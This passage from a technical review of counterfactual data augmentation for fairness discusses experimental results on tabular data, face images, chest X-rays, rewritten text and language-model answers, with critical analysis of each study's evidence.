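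| Column deleted | 88.2 | 32.9 / 11.8 | 86.0 | 2.0 / 5.3 | 65.5 | 4.8 / 4.8 | 88.2 | 8.2 / 8.2 |
| Projection | 87.4 | 32.4 / 13.6 | 85.9 | 2.0 / 5.5 | 65.4 | 4.8 / 4.7 | 88.2 | 8.1 / 7.7 |
| SenSR | 86.0 | 28.7 / 14.9 | 84.5 | 2.6 / 5.6 | 65.6 | 5.0 / 4.2 | 87.8 | 8.5 / 7.7 |
| SenSeI | 86.4 | 27.9 / 13.2 | 84.6 | 7.0 / 18.2 | 64.1 | 5.5 / 5.5 | 89.9 | 16.2 / 22.0 |
| LCIFR | 87.4 | 32.5 / 13.0 | 74.5 | 2.6 / 3.4 | 65.2 | 4.1 / 3.7 | 88.0 | 8.1 / 8.4 |
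| Twins | 88.0 | 26.1 / 10.4 | 86.1 | 1.6 / 4.6 | 64.8 | 4.1 / 4.5 | 87.1 | 8.7 / 9.5 |
| Twins, column deleted | 87.8 | 24.4 / 9.6 | 86.1 | 1.5 / 4.4 | 65.0 | 4.0 / 4.2 | 87.8 | 6.8 / 6.3 |
| AntiDRO | 87.9 | 17.5 / 5.5 | 86.6 | 1.5 / 4.1 | 64.4 | 2.9 / 4.0 | 88.0 | 6.3 / 4.9 |

The second is for logistic regression.

| Method | Adult: AUC | Adult: gaps | Law School: AUC | Law School: gaps | OULAD: AUC | OULAD: gaps | Dutch: AUC | Dutch: gaps |
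|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 90.0 | 31.8 / 10.3 | 86.1 | 3.7 / 11.7 | 63.0 | 8.4 / 9.1 | 89.6 | 17.8 / 21.8 |
| Column deleted | 90.0 | 30.8 / 9.4 | 86.2 | 2.0 / 7.3 | 62.5 | 5.4 / 5.9 | 87.5 | 8.4 / 9.1 |
| Projection | 81.4 | 25.1 / 23.3 | 85.8 | 2.2 / 8.7 | 65.2 | 5.3 / 5.5 | 86.6 | 7.7 / 8.0 |
| Twins | 89.7 | 24.7 / 8.7 | 86.2 | 1.8 / 6.6 | 62.2 | 6.4 / 7.1 | 85.4 | 9.6 / 10.7 |
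| Twins, column deleted | 89.6 | 23.0 / 8.1 | 86.2 | 1.8 / 6.3 | 60.8 | 5.1 / 5.8 | 87.4 | 7.1 / 7.1 |

Some competing methods did surprisingly badly on Law School, where SenSeI widened the gaps by 30 and 45 percent and LCIFR lost 11 points of AUC. Li and colleagues mostly kept the default settings of these methods and adjusted a few where a method broke down, so more careful tuning might have improved the results. On Adult, however, they tried seven settings for SenSeI and five for LCIFR, and twins still gave a better balance between AUC and fairness. The competing methods' results also varied much more between runs.

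### Adult and Law School

The strongest results are on Adult. Mixing in twins reduced the network's mean gap among high earners from 33.2 to 26.1 points, and AntiDRO reduced it to 17.5. Both methods lowered the AUC by about 0.3 percent. Deleting marital status barely changed the gap.

AntiDRO still left large score gaps in some pairs. On Adult, a quarter of the positive pairs had gaps above 20.0 points. Since the mean of 17.5 is close to that, a minority of pairs must have much larger gaps. The pattern is clearer on the Dutch census, where the mean gap of 6.3 points exceeds the upper quartile of 6.1, so at least three quarters of the pairs have gaps below the average.

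Part of the improvement on Adult could come from compressed scores, which would not show up in AUC or average precision. AntiDRO reduced the mean gap among high earners by 47 percent and the upper quartile by 58 percent, so it did more than shrink all the scores by the same factor. But Li and colleagues don't report a measure that depends on the scores themselves, such as the logistic loss, so some compression remains possible.

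On Law School, twins improved both fairness and prediction. The network's AUC rose from 85.7 to 86.1. Its mean gap fell from 5.4 to 1.6 points among students who passed the bar exam and from 12.6 to 4.6 among those who failed. AntiDRO did slightly better still. But deleting race also raised the AUC, to 86.0, and achieved nine tenths of the twins' reduction in the gap among students who passed. The result for students who failed depends on only 118 pairs.

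### When twins outnumber the records

Twins did not do as well on the Dutch census. The AUC of the logistic regression fell 4.6 percent, from 89.6 to 85.4, and the network's fell 3.5 percent. Deleting the sex attribute lowered the AUCs by only 2.3 and 2.2 percent and left smaller gaps. The logistic regression on OULAD shows the same pattern, though the differences in AUC are small.

A likely reason is the number of twins, since a model can overcorrect when there is more than one per record, as in the student example. Suppose the data contain as many men as women, and each record has $c$ twins on average. A woman's twin enters the table as a man but keeps her label. If shares $\mu_m$ and $\mu_w$ of the real men and women have positive labels, the difference between the sexes in the enlarged table is

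$$\frac{\mu_m + c\,\mu_w}{1+c} - \frac{\mu_w + c\,\mu_m}{1+c} = \frac{1-c}{1+c}\,(\mu_m - \mu_w)$$

Adding more than one twin per record reverses the difference between groups. Li and colleagues added 2.05 twins per record to the Dutch census, where the sexes are about equally common and 62.6 percent of men and 32.7 percent of women have high-level occupations. If the twins are spread evenly, the men's 30-point lead becomes a 10-point lead for women.

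A classifier that sees the sex column would then learn to favour women slightly. This would make it worse at predicting real occupations and replace the old gap with a smaller one in the opposite direction. Li and colleagues report only the size of each gap, so we cannot check which sex it favoured. But the other Dutch results fit this explanation. With the same twins and the sex column deleted, the logistic regression's AUC recovered to 87.4, almost the same as with deletion alone, and both gaps fell to 7.1 points. AntiDRO had an even larger pool of twins, but it trains on at most one twin per record at a time, which keeps the table nearly balanced. Its AUC on the Dutch census was 88.0, compared with 87.1 for mixing.

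If this is right, part of AntiDRO's advantage over mixing comes from the number of twins it uses, not from choosing the worst one. Repeating the Dutch experiment with one twin per record would show how large that part is.

The OULAD results fit less well. Li and colleagues added more than five twins per record there, which is too many for an attribute with a few age bands. Yet the network trained on these twins had smaller gaps than the network trained without age. Deleting age in addition to adding twins lowered the AUC of the logistic regression further, to 60.8. Perhaps the many generated records outweighed the real ones. No method predicted well on this dataset, where an AUC of 65 is closer to guessing (50) than to the scores on the other datasets.

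On Adult, adding more twins kept reducing the gaps, even at four per record. This is consistent with the explanation, because marital status has several values and each additional value raises the number of twins needed for balance by one.

The comparison between deletion with and without twins is the clearest evidence of what the twins contribute, because it avoids the problem of imbalance: the classifier cannot use the deleted column. Across the four datasets and two models, adding twins to deletion reduced the mean gap by 6 to 26 percent for positive pairs and by 1 to 23 percent for negative pairs. The AUC ranged from 0.1 points higher to 0.5 points lower, except for the logistic regression on OULAD, which lost 1.7 points.

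### Random twins

Li and colleagues also tested whether the twins have to be realistic. They made random twins of the Adult records by changing at most one discrete feature to a random value, shifting the continuous features by random amounts within the threshold, and randomly changing marital status. They then added different numbers of these twins to the neural network's training data.

| Added to the training data | AUC | Mean gap, positive pairs | Upper quartile |
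|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 88.18 | 33.21 | 47.84 |
| 100% random twins | 88.25 | 31.33 | 44.69 |
| 200% random twins | 88.18 | 30.16 | 42.51 |
| 300% random twins | 88.19 | 29.48 | 39.77 |
| 500% random twins | 88.08 | 27.94 | 39.31 |
| 45% generated twins | 87.95 | 26.05 | 35.76 |

The generated twins reduced the gap more than random twins did, even when there were eleven times as many random twins. But adding five random twins per record still reduced the gap by 16 percent, with a smaller loss of AUC. Since random twins require no neural network, a user who doesn't mind a larger training set might prefer them.

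A simple rule could have removed another disadvantage of the random twins. A husband's unmarried twin needs a different entry in the relationship column. If the procedure was equally likely to change one discrete feature or none, and chose uniformly among the seven features, it changed this column in only one twin in 14, so most of the husbands' unmarried twins were still listed as husbands. A user could instead change marital status every time and pick a relationship that fits it. Li and colleagues did not compare their generator with such a rule, so it is unclear how much of its benefit comes from anything beyond learning the link between these two columns.

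### A better classifier without twins

The final experiment used XGBoost, a software library that combines many small decision trees. It was the only test of twins with a tree-based model, and the benefit was smaller.

| Classifier on Adult | AUC | Positive pairs: mean / upper quartile | Negative pairs: mean / upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network | 88.2 | 33.2 / 47.8 | 13.0 / 23.4 |
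| Neural network with AntiDRO | 87.9 | 17.5 / 20.0 | 5.5 / 6.9 |
| XGBoost | 92.6 | 10.3 / 15.5 | 11.6 / 18.4 |
| XGBoost with twins | 92.6 | 8.9 / 15.3 | 10.5 / 17.5 |

Twins reduced XGBoost's mean gaps by 14 percent among high earners and 9 percent among low earners, with almost no loss in AUC. The upper quartiles fell by only 1 and 5 percent, so the pairs with wide gaps improved little.

Ordinary XGBoost had a much smaller gap among high earners than the network trained with AntiDRO, and its AUC was almost five points higher. For high earners, changing the model helped more than any fairness method did. Among low earners, however, XGBoost's mean gap was about twice AntiDRO's.

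The network was also a weak starting point, since even the logistic regression predicted better on Adult, with an AUC of 90.0 against 88.2. A poorly fitted network may have had larger gaps to reduce, so the 47 percent improvement might not carry over to a well-tuned model. Li and colleagues did not publish results for AntiDRO with XGBoost.

### High earners with no comparable partner

The results for Adult's high earners depend on 193 test pairs, or at most 386 people. About 3,700 people in the test data are high earners, so the test leaves out roughly nine in ten of them. Zhao and Ng recommend checking coverage before choosing a similarity threshold. A strict threshold leaves many people without a match, while a loose one pairs people who are not meaningfully similar. For Adult, loosening the thresholds would add high earners to the test, but some of the gaps within pairs would then reflect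 real differences between the people.

A sample of 193 pairs also makes small differences uncertain. If the gaps have a standard deviation of 25 points, which is plausible given their mean and upper quartile, the standard error of the mean is about 1.8 points, or more if the same people appear in several pairs. AntiDRO's reduction of nearly 16 points is much larger than this error. The difference between twins (26.1 points) and twins with the column deleted (24.4) is less certain, although comparing the methods on the same pairs helps. Averaging five runs of the network reduces the randomness from training, but not the uncertainty from having few test pairs.

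Li and colleagues protect marital status on Adult, while other researchers usually protect sex, race or age, so the results are not comparable. Deletion works especially poorly for marital status because another column nearly duplicates it, which leaves more room for twins to help. On the Law School data, where race has no such duplicate, deletion accounted for most of the improvement. Li and colleagues also chose the test pairs with the same thresholds as the training twins, which probably favours their method.

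### Removing or adding selected records

AIM, the method of Liu and colleagues, removes records with high scores for label bias or adds blends of records with low scores, instead of generating a twin of every record. They cite the work on antidote data but don't include it in their experiments.

They compared AIM with other fairness methods on the Adult dataset, using a neural network. Consistency below is the share of predictions that stay the same when sex or race is flipped, and the equalized odds gap is in percentage points.

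| Method | Sex: accuracy | Sex: consistency | Sex: odds gap | Race: accuracy | Race: consistency | Race: odds gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 84.4% | 93.9% | 11.6 | 84.4% | 98.2% | 9.6 |
| SenSR | 82.7% | 99.9% | 16.3 | 82.7% | 99.9% | 6.0 |
| SenSeI | 83.1% | 97.6% | 15.5 | 83.1% | 98.4% | 10.9 |
| AIM, records removed | 83.7% | 98.2% | 7.3 | 84.5% | 99.2% | 6.5 |
| AIM, records added | 84.4% | 98.7% | 7.6 | 84.4% | 99.3% | 6.4 |

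AIM kept accuracy close to that of ordinary training and improved both fairness measures. For sex, SenSR was more consistent but had a much larger equalized odds gap. For race, the odds gap changed by less than it varied between runs, and consistency was high from the start.

High consistency is weak evidence of individual fairness, since deleting the attribute's column would raise it to 100 percent. SenSR was almost perfectly consistent here, but when Li and colleagues tested it with marital status on real pairs, it reduced the gap among high earners by only 14 percent and increased the gap among low earners by 14 percent. The two tests used different attributes, so the results don't contradict each other, but they show that a method can do well on one kind of test and poorly on the other.

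On Adult, AIM improves group fairness by weakening the link between sex and income. High earners are the minority in this dataset, making up 31.2 percent of men and 11.4 percent of women in the original data. AIM removes records of low-earning women or adds records of high-earning women, and either change raises the share of women who are high earners. On COMPAS, removing the same number of records at random did not make the predictions fairer, so the choice of records matters.

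Liu and colleagues also report that removal raised the network's AUC from 75.7 to 78.3. They seem to have computed these values from yes-or-no decisions instead of scores, which would make the AUC equal to the balanced accuracy. The 75.7 is close to the balanced accuracy of 76.2 percent that Li and colleagues measured for a classifier trained on the original Adult records. Removing low earners makes a classifier predict high incomes more often, which can raise balanced accuracy even if the classifier doesn't rank people any better. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that much of AIM's advantage in predictive performance comes from this correction for class imbalance.

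They checked the scores on artificial data where they knew which labels were unfair. AIM classified between 97.0 and 99.8 percent of the records correctly. In the datasets with unfairness towards individuals, only 10 percent of the tested group had altered labels, so a method that flagged nobody would have been right for 90 percent of that group. AIM still did much better, though real prejudice is unlikely to be as simple as randomly flipped labels.

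### Balancing groups with synthetic people

Generated data can also make a small group larger. The added records represent new members of the group and aren't paired with originals, so nothing forces the classifier to treat similar men and women alike. The standard tool, SMOTE, creates a new record by interpolating between existing records in the small group. CTGAN and language models can also generate records.

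Ronval, Nijssen and Bothmann (2024), in *Can Generative AI-based Data Balancing Mitigate Unfairness Issues in Machine Learning?*, compared SMOTE, CTGAN and GReaT (a small language model trained to write table rows as text) on German credit and Berkeley admissions data. With each generator, they added enough synthetic records of women to match the number of men. As a baseline, they instead discarded men's records at random until the numbers were equal. The table shows results for a random forest, which combines many decision trees, on real German credit records withheld from the generators.

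| Training data | Accuracy | AUC | Difference in positive predictions | Equalized odds difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men discarded | 73.0% | 0.761 | 0.013 | 0.084 |
| SMOTE women added | 77.5% | 0.770 | 0.005 | 0.039 |
| CTGAN women added | 76.0% | 0.771 | 0.036 | 0.054 |
| GReaT women added | 76.0% | 0.766 | 0.072 | 0.045 |
| GReaT records only | 69.5% | 0.732 | 0.026 | 0.033 |

SMOTE has the best accuracy and the smallest difference in positive predictions, although it is the simplest generator. But the test set contains only 200 people, so SMOTE's lead in accuracy over discarding men is only nine correct predictions. In repeated tests on random splits of each balanced dataset, Ronval and colleagues found that most differences on the German data were not statistically significant. On the Berkeley data, SMOTE did badly, with a difference in positive predictions of 0.40 compared with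 0.18 for the baseline.

Adding women also gives the classifier more training records than discarding men does, which could explain some of the gain in accuracy. The experiment has no classifier trained on the original, unbalanced data, so it cannot show whether balancing helped.

The last row shows that testing on generated data can overstate accuracy. A random forest trained only on GReaT's records was 77.2 percent accurate on other records from GReaT but 69.5 percent accurate on records of real people. Predicting that everyone is a good credit risk would be about as accurate, at about 70 percent.

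*Synthetic Tabular Data Generation for Class Imbalance and Fairness* (2024) compares more generators, with similarly mixed results. In one test with sex as the protected attribute, a classifier trained on real data had an AUC of 0.68 and a parity difference of 0.058. TabFairGAN, a GAN designed to produce fair tables, lowered the difference to 0.042, but the AUC fell to 0.50, which is no better than guessing. Most of the other generators kept accuracy between 72 and 76 percent, with parity differences from 0.019 to 0.067. *Data augmentation for the generalizability and transportability of fairness* (2026) applies SMOTE and CTGAN to a heart failure algorithm.

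### Comparisons by other researchers

The results above for antidote data and AntiDRO all come from the people who designed those methods. Later comparisons mainly add evidence about related methods. Tian and colleagues, for example, compared CLAIRE with their own method, EXOC, which did better on both prediction and fairness. *FairContrast* (2025) includes flip twins among its comparison methods, but it uses them in training that brings the representations of matched records closer together, so it does not test them as ordinary augmentation.

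Some alternatives edit or reweight the existing records. *FairSHAP* (2025) changes selected parts of the training data, whereas a competing method that removes correlations with the protected attribute altered more than 95 percent of the data. With FairSHAP, accuracy rose on COMPAS and two other datasets and fell slightly on the rest.

*IFFair* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) leaves features and labels unchanged and reduces the weight of records that contribute to unfairness, as far as a limit on lost performance allows. It identifies these records by estimating each one's effect on the model's loss for each group. Yang and colleagues tested two versions with logistic regression on seven datasets, using four measures of group fairness. The version that gives all the harmful records the same new weight improved fairness by more than half in 17 of the 28 combinations of dataset and measure,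 and the version that adjusts each weight separately did so in 19. They compared *IFFair* with seven other methods, including deletion but not generated twins, and did not measure gaps between similar people, so we cannot tell from their results whether reweighting could replace twins with less effort.

Newer datasets would make such comparisons more informative. Benítez-Peña and colleagues reviewed studies that combine individual and group fairness, and found that Adult, COMPAS and German credit each appeared in about a fifth of them. Wasif and colleagues also tested their federated method on 60,000 Californian records from Folktables, a newer collection of census data. They predicted income and residential mobility, and created each twin by switching the person's race to another of about nine groups, chosen at random. Their method had the lowest share of changed decisions in all four settings,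 but the twins again came from their own procedure.

Repeating the antidote experiments on such data should be feasible because Li and colleagues released their code. By comparison, Benítez-Peña and colleagues found public code for only 56 percent of the methods they reviewed.

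## Results on images and text

Images and text have no separate column for protected attributes such as sex or race. The information is spread across thousands of pixels, or across pronouns, names and titles, so making a twin means editing the picture or rewriting the sentence. The rest of the method is the same as for tables, and the twin usually keeps the original's label. Twins have fewer competing methods here than on tables, because there is no protected column to delete.

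### Editing faces in latent space

An early version used pairs of artificial faces. Ramaswamy, Kim and Russakovsky (2020), in *Fair Attribute Classification through Latent Space De-biasing*, started from a GAN that turns a list of 512 random numbers, $z$, into a face. They illustrate the problem with hats and glasses. People often wear hats and sunglasses together, so changing $z$ in the direction that adds glasses tends to add a hat too. To avoid this, they fitted one linear classifier on $z$ for the target (hats), with weights $w_t$, and one for the protected attribute (glasses), with weights $w_g$ and constant $b_g$. If both weight vectors have length 1, the twin is

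$$z' = z - 2\,\frac{w_g \cdot z + b_g}{1 - (w_g \cdot w_t)^2}\,\big(w_g - (w_g \cdot w_t)\, w_t\big)$$

The last bracket is the glasses direction without the part that points towards hats. Take $w_g = (1, 0)$, $w_t = (0.6, 0.8)$, $z = (1, 1)$ and no constants. The face scores 1 for glasses and 1.4 for a hat. Changing only the sign of the first number in $z$ would lower the hat score to 0.2. The formula gives $z' = (-1, 2.5)$, which scores −1 for glasses and still scores 1.4 for a hat.

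Ramaswamy and colleagues added 160,000 such pairs to 162,770 real celebrity photographs from the CelebA dataset, with perceived gender as the protected attribute. For 14 targets whose labels seemed not to depend on gender, such as wearing a hat, the average difference between men's and women's false negative rates fell from 16.7 to 13.9 points. Average precision fell from 83.9 to 83.0. The improvement in fairness is uncertain because the confidence intervals were about five points either way.

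A second test better isolates the twins' contribution. The difference on validation images was 19.7 points when the training data included only the first face of each pair and 16.1 when it included both, so adding artificial faces without their twins was not enough. The method did badly when the target was strongly linked to gender, leaving a difference of 23.9 points, compared with 14.9 for a rival method that trains a separate classifier for each gender. Ramaswamy and colleagues also tried making twins of real photographs but saw no appreciable improvement.

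### Face pairs checked by people

Tests on generated twins are unreliable if the generator is poor. In *Do Counterfactually Fair Image Classifiers Satisfy Group Fairness?* (2024), Jung, Yu and colleagues had people check the test pairs. To make the pairs, they gave 720 photographs from CelebA and 632 from another collection, LFW, to a diffusion model that edits pictures according to written instructions, such as "turn the woman into a man".

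Five annotators then checked whether features such as facial hair, jawline and hairline had changed correctly in every pair, and whether the rest of the face had stayed the same. Pairs with at least three favourable votes went into the final datasets. Only 230 pairs (32 percent) were kept for CelebA-CF and 144 (23 percent) for LFW-CF. Five new annotators found that the editor had changed sex correctly in 97 percent of the final CelebA pairs and 99 percent of the LFW pairs. They also found that it had preserved hair colour in 96 percent and smiles in 94 percent.

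The classifiers had to recognise blond hair in CelebA and smiles in LFW. The twins used for training came from the same editor, but no one checked them, so many were probably faulty. In the table, the switch rate is measured on the checked pairs and the odds gap on the original test photographs. The odds gap is the largest percentage-point difference in prediction rates between men and women with the same true label.

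| Training method | CelebA: accuracy | CelebA: switch rate | CelebA: odds gap | LFW: accuracy | LFW: switch rate | LFW: odds gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.5% | 10.3% | 47.1 | 90.9% | 18.1% | 7.7 |
| Twins added | 95.4% | 4.7% | 44.7 | 90.3% | 12.2% | 7.9 |
| Gap penalty | 94.1% | 2.5% | 51.0 | 89.8% | 9.2% | 8.7 |
| SenSeI | 95.3% | 8.0% | 52.3 | 87.8% | 16.1% | 9.2 |
| MFD with twins added | 93.8% | 3.9% | 14.4 | 89.9% | 19.4% | 2.5 |
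| CKD | 93.1% | 4.4% | 13.2 | 89.3% | 7.9% | 1.9 |

Simply adding twins more than halved the switch rate on CelebA and lowered accuracy by 0.1 points. This is some of the better evidence for augmentation because people had checked the test twins. However, the improvement amounts to only about 13 fewer switches on 230 pairs.

The gap penalty removed three quarters of the switches on CelebA, but it did not fix group fairness. The odds gap rose from 47.1 to 51.0 points, though this may not be a real increase, because the gap varied by more than that between runs of ordinary training (a standard deviation of 5.6).

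### Why the two kinds of fairness come apart

Jung and colleagues blame attributes that are correlated with sex but not caused by it, such as hair length. A long-haired woman's twin is a long-haired man, so a classifier that relies on hair length treats the two alike and passes the test on pairs. It still treats women and men differently on average because more women than men have long hair.

Suppose a classifier recognises 90 percent of blond people with long hair and 50 percent of those with short hair. If 80 percent of blond women and 20 percent of blond men have long hair, the classifier recognises 82 percent of blond women and 58 percent of blond men. This 24-point gap can exist even when the switch rate is zero.

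Their theorem limits how far apart the groups can be. For a counterfactually fair classifier, under their causal model,

$$\big|P(\hat{Y}=y' \mid A=0, Y=y) - P(\hat{Y}=y' \mid A=1, Y=y)\big| \le \sum_{x_Y} P(x_Y \mid Y=y)\, \max_{g,\,g'} \big|P(\hat{Y}=y' \mid x_Y, g) - P(\hat{Y}=y' \mid x_Y, g')\big|$$

Here $x_Y$ is the part of the picture that shows the label, such as hair colour, and $g$ and $g'$ are two possible appearances of the hidden attribute. The right-hand side is the most that changing hair length can alter the prediction, which is 40 points in the example. A classifier that ignores hair length therefore has no odds gap. The theorem allows a large gap for a classifier that uses hair length, but does not imply one.

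Earlier studies found that counterfactual fairness did bring group fairness on tabular data. Jung and colleagues explain the difference by what the attribute means in each kind of data. In a table, sex is usually not caused by any other column, so every feature linked to it is an effect and changes in the twin. In a photograph, "sex" means visible traits, which can share causes with hair length. But some tables have the same problem. The married manager's correctly adjusted twin is still 44, so a classifier can treat every such record and its twin alike and still favour married people because they are older.

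To test the explanation, Jung and colleagues edited the hair length in 160 CelebA photographs. The edits changed 15.3 percent of the ordinary classifier's predictions and 20.4 percent of the predictions from the classifier with the gap penalty. Training a classifier to ignore sex had apparently made it rely more on hair length. They also built an artificial dataset in which one kind of image noise stood in for sex and another for hair length. The penalised classifier's odds gap grew as they strengthened the link between the two kinds of noise, which supports the explanation more directly.

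Their remedy, counterfactual knowledge distillation (CKD), uses an ordinary classifier as a teacher, because it relies less on hair than the penalised one. For each photograph $x$ and twin $\hat{x}$, the teacher's two internal representations are averaged into a target $t$, and the new classifier's representation $f$ has to match it for both:

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\big(\lVert f(x) - t \rVert^2 + \lVert f(\hat{x}) - t \rVert^2\big)$$

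Training adds this term and a gap penalty to the usual loss. On CelebA, CKD reduced the odds gap from 47.1 to 13.2 points and more than halved the switch rate, but accuracy fell by 2.4 points. The odds gap depends heavily on the choice of teacher, and was 34.5 points when the penalised classifier served as the teacher.

CKD's advantage over simpler combinations is less clear. MFD, an older method that makes a model's internal representations of the two groups similar, did about as well on CelebA when also trained on twins, and was slightly more accurate. On LFW, however, that combination left the switch rate at 19.4 percent, while CKD lowered it to 7.9 percent.

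### A code for what the attributes share

*CAD-VAE* uses an autoencoder with four latent codes: one for the target (smiling), one for the protected attribute (sex), one for features linked to both, and one for everything else. To make a counterfactual face, it replaces the codes for sex and for shared features with those of a reference photograph. Men may then gain a moustache and women makeup, although nobody specified these changes in a causal graph. Whether makeup should change is debatable, since wearing it is a habit associated with sex, not a bodily trait.

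Classifiers trained on the codes recognised smiles in CelebA with 93.9 percent accuracy and an equalized odds difference of 0.021. The most accurate of the six competing autoencoders reached 91.9 percent, with a difference of 0.047. These classifiers did not train on the generated faces, so the result supports the separation of the codes but does not test augmentation with twins.

### Chest X-rays

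Medical images show more clearly what happens to the features an editor was not asked to change. Ibrahim, Evans and Kamnitsas (2026), in *To do(x) or not to do(x)*, trained classifiers to detect pleural effusion, a build-up of fluid around the lungs, in the CheXpert collection of 187,000 X-rays. They assumed that age affects both effusion and lung volume, and that effusion reduces lung volume. They then compared three ways of telling the generator what a counterfactual patient should look like:

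- The deterministic version changes the chosen variable and keeps the others fixed, as a flip twin does.
- The undirected version also updates every associated variable, whichever causes which.
- The causal version updates only the effects of the chosen variable, as an adjusted twin does.

The researchers created a bias by selecting training data in which most men were healthy and most women had effusion. They then added one synthetic image per real one, with the proportions reversed, and tested the classifier on unbiased data. Their example edits change the disease, and therefore the label, but keep the patient's sex. Reddy and colleagues prefer this kind of augmentation.

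Across 21 combinations of bias and available labels, the average AUC was 78.9 without synthetic images. It rose to 79.8 with deterministic edits, 81.5 with undirected ones and 81.7 with causal ones. Entirely new images did slightly better, with 82.3 for the causal version. Edits of real X-rays looked more realistic than new images but were less varied when few images had labels. When every man in the training data was healthy and every woman was ill, the generator had no example of a healthy woman to learn from, and even causal edits raised the AUC only from 50.3 to 52.7.

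Ibrahim and colleagues trained classifiers on CheXpert and also tested them on MIMIC, a collection from another hospital. Only a tenth of the training images had labels. The last two columns give the difference in AUC between the sexes and between the best and worst age groups.

| Synthetic images added | Accuracy | AUC | Sex gap | Age gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72.6% | 87.3 | 2.1 | 8.7 |
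| Deterministic edits | 75.2% | 89.1 | 2.0 | 6.2 |
| Undirected edits | 76.5% | 89.4 | 2.0 | 7.7 |
| Causal edits | 76.4% | 89.7 | 1.9 | 6.7 |
| New images, causal version | 76.0% | 89.2 | 2.0 | 5.2 |

All the synthetic images improved accuracy at the second hospital, which suggests that the classifiers had not just adapted to peculiarities of CheXpert. The sex gap was already small and barely changed. The age gap fell least with undirected edits. In CheXpert, patients with effusion are 63.1 years old on average and the others 58.7, so an undirected edit that removes the disease also tends to make the patient look younger. This strengthens the link between age and illness in the training data.

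The causal version depends on an accurate causal graph. When Ibrahim and colleagues deliberately reversed the graph's arrows on coloured digits with known causes, the causal version did as badly as the worse of the other two in every test. They measured only overall performance and differences between groups, not whether an individual patient and their counterfactual get the same diagnosis. Ma, Quinzan and colleagues (2025) address that question in *AI Alignment in Medical Imaging* with a statistical test that uses a diffusion model to vary the protected attribute in X-rays and checks whether a trained classifier's predictions depend on it.

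### Rewriting sentences

The simplest way to make a twin of a sentence is to replace words using a list, so that "she" becomes "he" and "daughter" becomes "son". This can cause errors because the right replacement depends on context. "Her" can become "him" or "his", and one tool turned "her friends cheek" into "him friends cheek". "Black" may describe a person or a car. Replacing Queen Victoria in a passage also requires changing every later reference to her.

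Qian, Ross and colleagues (2022), in *Perturbation Augmentation for Fairer NLP*, trained a language model to rewrite passages by changing someone's gender, race or age. They first paid 524 people to produce 98,583 such rewrites. The model receives a passage, the word to change and the new attribute, and learns to reproduce the human version. It scored 86.7 on BLEU, a standard measure of overlap with human rewrites, compared with 80.6 and 72.3 for two rule-based tools. It still made mistakes, such as writing "A" before "Asian".

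The rewriter deliberately leaves words such as "surgeon" and "pink" unchanged, even though they are statistically linked to gender. If "he" becomes "she" and "surgeon" stays, the new text weakens the association between surgeons and men. Keeping a proxy is less of a problem here than in the flip twin of a husband's record, because a female surgeon is plausible.

Qian and colleagues replaced the original passages with rewritten ones, so the amount of data stayed the same. They did this in pre-training, where a model learns from general text, and in fine-tuning, where it learns a specific task from labelled examples. They did not change the labels. The table shows results for the models pre-trained on the larger dataset. The switch rate compares predictions for the original and rewritten test passages.

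| Pre-training text | Fine-tuning text | Average task score | Switch rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Original | 84.3 | 4.7% |
| Original | Rewritten | 83.9 | 3.2% |
| Rewritten | Original | 84.7 | 3.6% |
| Rewritten | Rewritten | 84.1 | 3.2% |

Rewriting the fine-tuning data reduced the ordinary model's switch rate by about a third, with little loss in performance. But the same rewriter produced both the training and test passages, so the test is partly circular. Separate tests for stereotypes gave mixed results. After pre-training on rewritten text, the share of word association tests that showed significant bias fell from 60 to 37 percent, but a sentence-pair test showed slightly more racial bias.

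The copied label can also be wrong. The rewriter changed Queen Victoria to King Victor, who never existed. This is harmless for a sentiment classifier, but it turns a true statement about the queen into a false one about the king. Qian and colleagues therefore warn against using the method to train misinformation detectors.

Newer language models can choose replacements that fit the context. In *Textual Data Bias Detection and Mitigation* (2025), a language model picks from a word list, so that "young researcher" becomes "senior researcher" rather than "oldmen researcher". Better wording does not guarantee fairer classifiers, though. In *LLM-Guided Synthetic Augmentation (LGSA) for Mitigating Bias in AI Systems* (2025), rewriting by a language model reduced the accuracy gap between male and female examples from 7.2 points to 1.9, while swapping the pronouns reduced it to 0.7.

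### Language models that write answers

Chatbots are harder to test than classifiers, because two answers can give the same advice in different words, or differ only in tone. A chatbot's answers also vary between runs, and *Position* (2026) recommends controlling this randomness when comparing paired prompts. When a language model gives grades, the older measures still work. *Counterfactual Fairness Evaluation of LLM-Based Contact Center Agent Quality Assurance System* (2026) describes a test that changes names and other identity cues in call transcripts and counts how often the model's assessment of the employee changes.

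Demir, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance*, tried to train language models to stop giving different open-ended answers to prompts that differ only in gender (female or male) or race (Black or white). They built about 2,500 pairs of such prompts. Each pair has one of three labels: the answers should match, the answers should differ because the attribute matters, or either is acceptable. They trained only on pairs whose answers should match.

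The starting model had 4 billion parameters and was fine-tuned on conversations that mentioned no people. It treated the groups alike but was not very helpful. Ordinary reinforcement learning made it more helpful but also widened the differences between groups, both in yes-or-no decisions and in open-ended answers. In this procedure, the model writes several answers to a prompt, a reward model trained on human preferences scores them, and training makes the higher-scoring answers more likely. Three other language models judged the open-ended answers for substance, tone and assumptions about the user's abilities.

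One cause was the reward model, which gave the same answer a higher score when the prompt described a white person or a man. Standard training compares answers only within one prompt, so it never notices if the woman's answers are worse than the man's. The most successful remedy compares them directly. If $x$ and $x'$ are the two prompts, $y$ and $y'$ are answers to them, $r$ is the reward and $\tau$ swaps the demographic words in an answer, it penalises

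$$\tfrac{1}{2}\big(\mathbb{E}[r(x,y)] - \mathbb{E}[r(x,\tau(y'))]\big)^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}\big(\mathbb{E}[r(x',y')] - \mathbb{E}[r(x',\tau(y))]\big)^2$$

If the reward model adds two points to every answer to the man's prompt, comparing raw rewards would show a two-point difference even if the advice was identical. The formula scores both sets of answers under the same prompt, so the two points cancel out.

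This version scored highest on open-ended answers and was about as helpful as ordinary reinforcement learning. Its remaining failures were mostly unnecessary remarks about the person's identity. A simpler method, which makes the model's word-by-word probabilities similar for the two prompts, did well on yes-or-no questions but much worse on open-ended answers. The same yes-or-no answer for two people is therefore weak evidence that the model would give them equally good advice.

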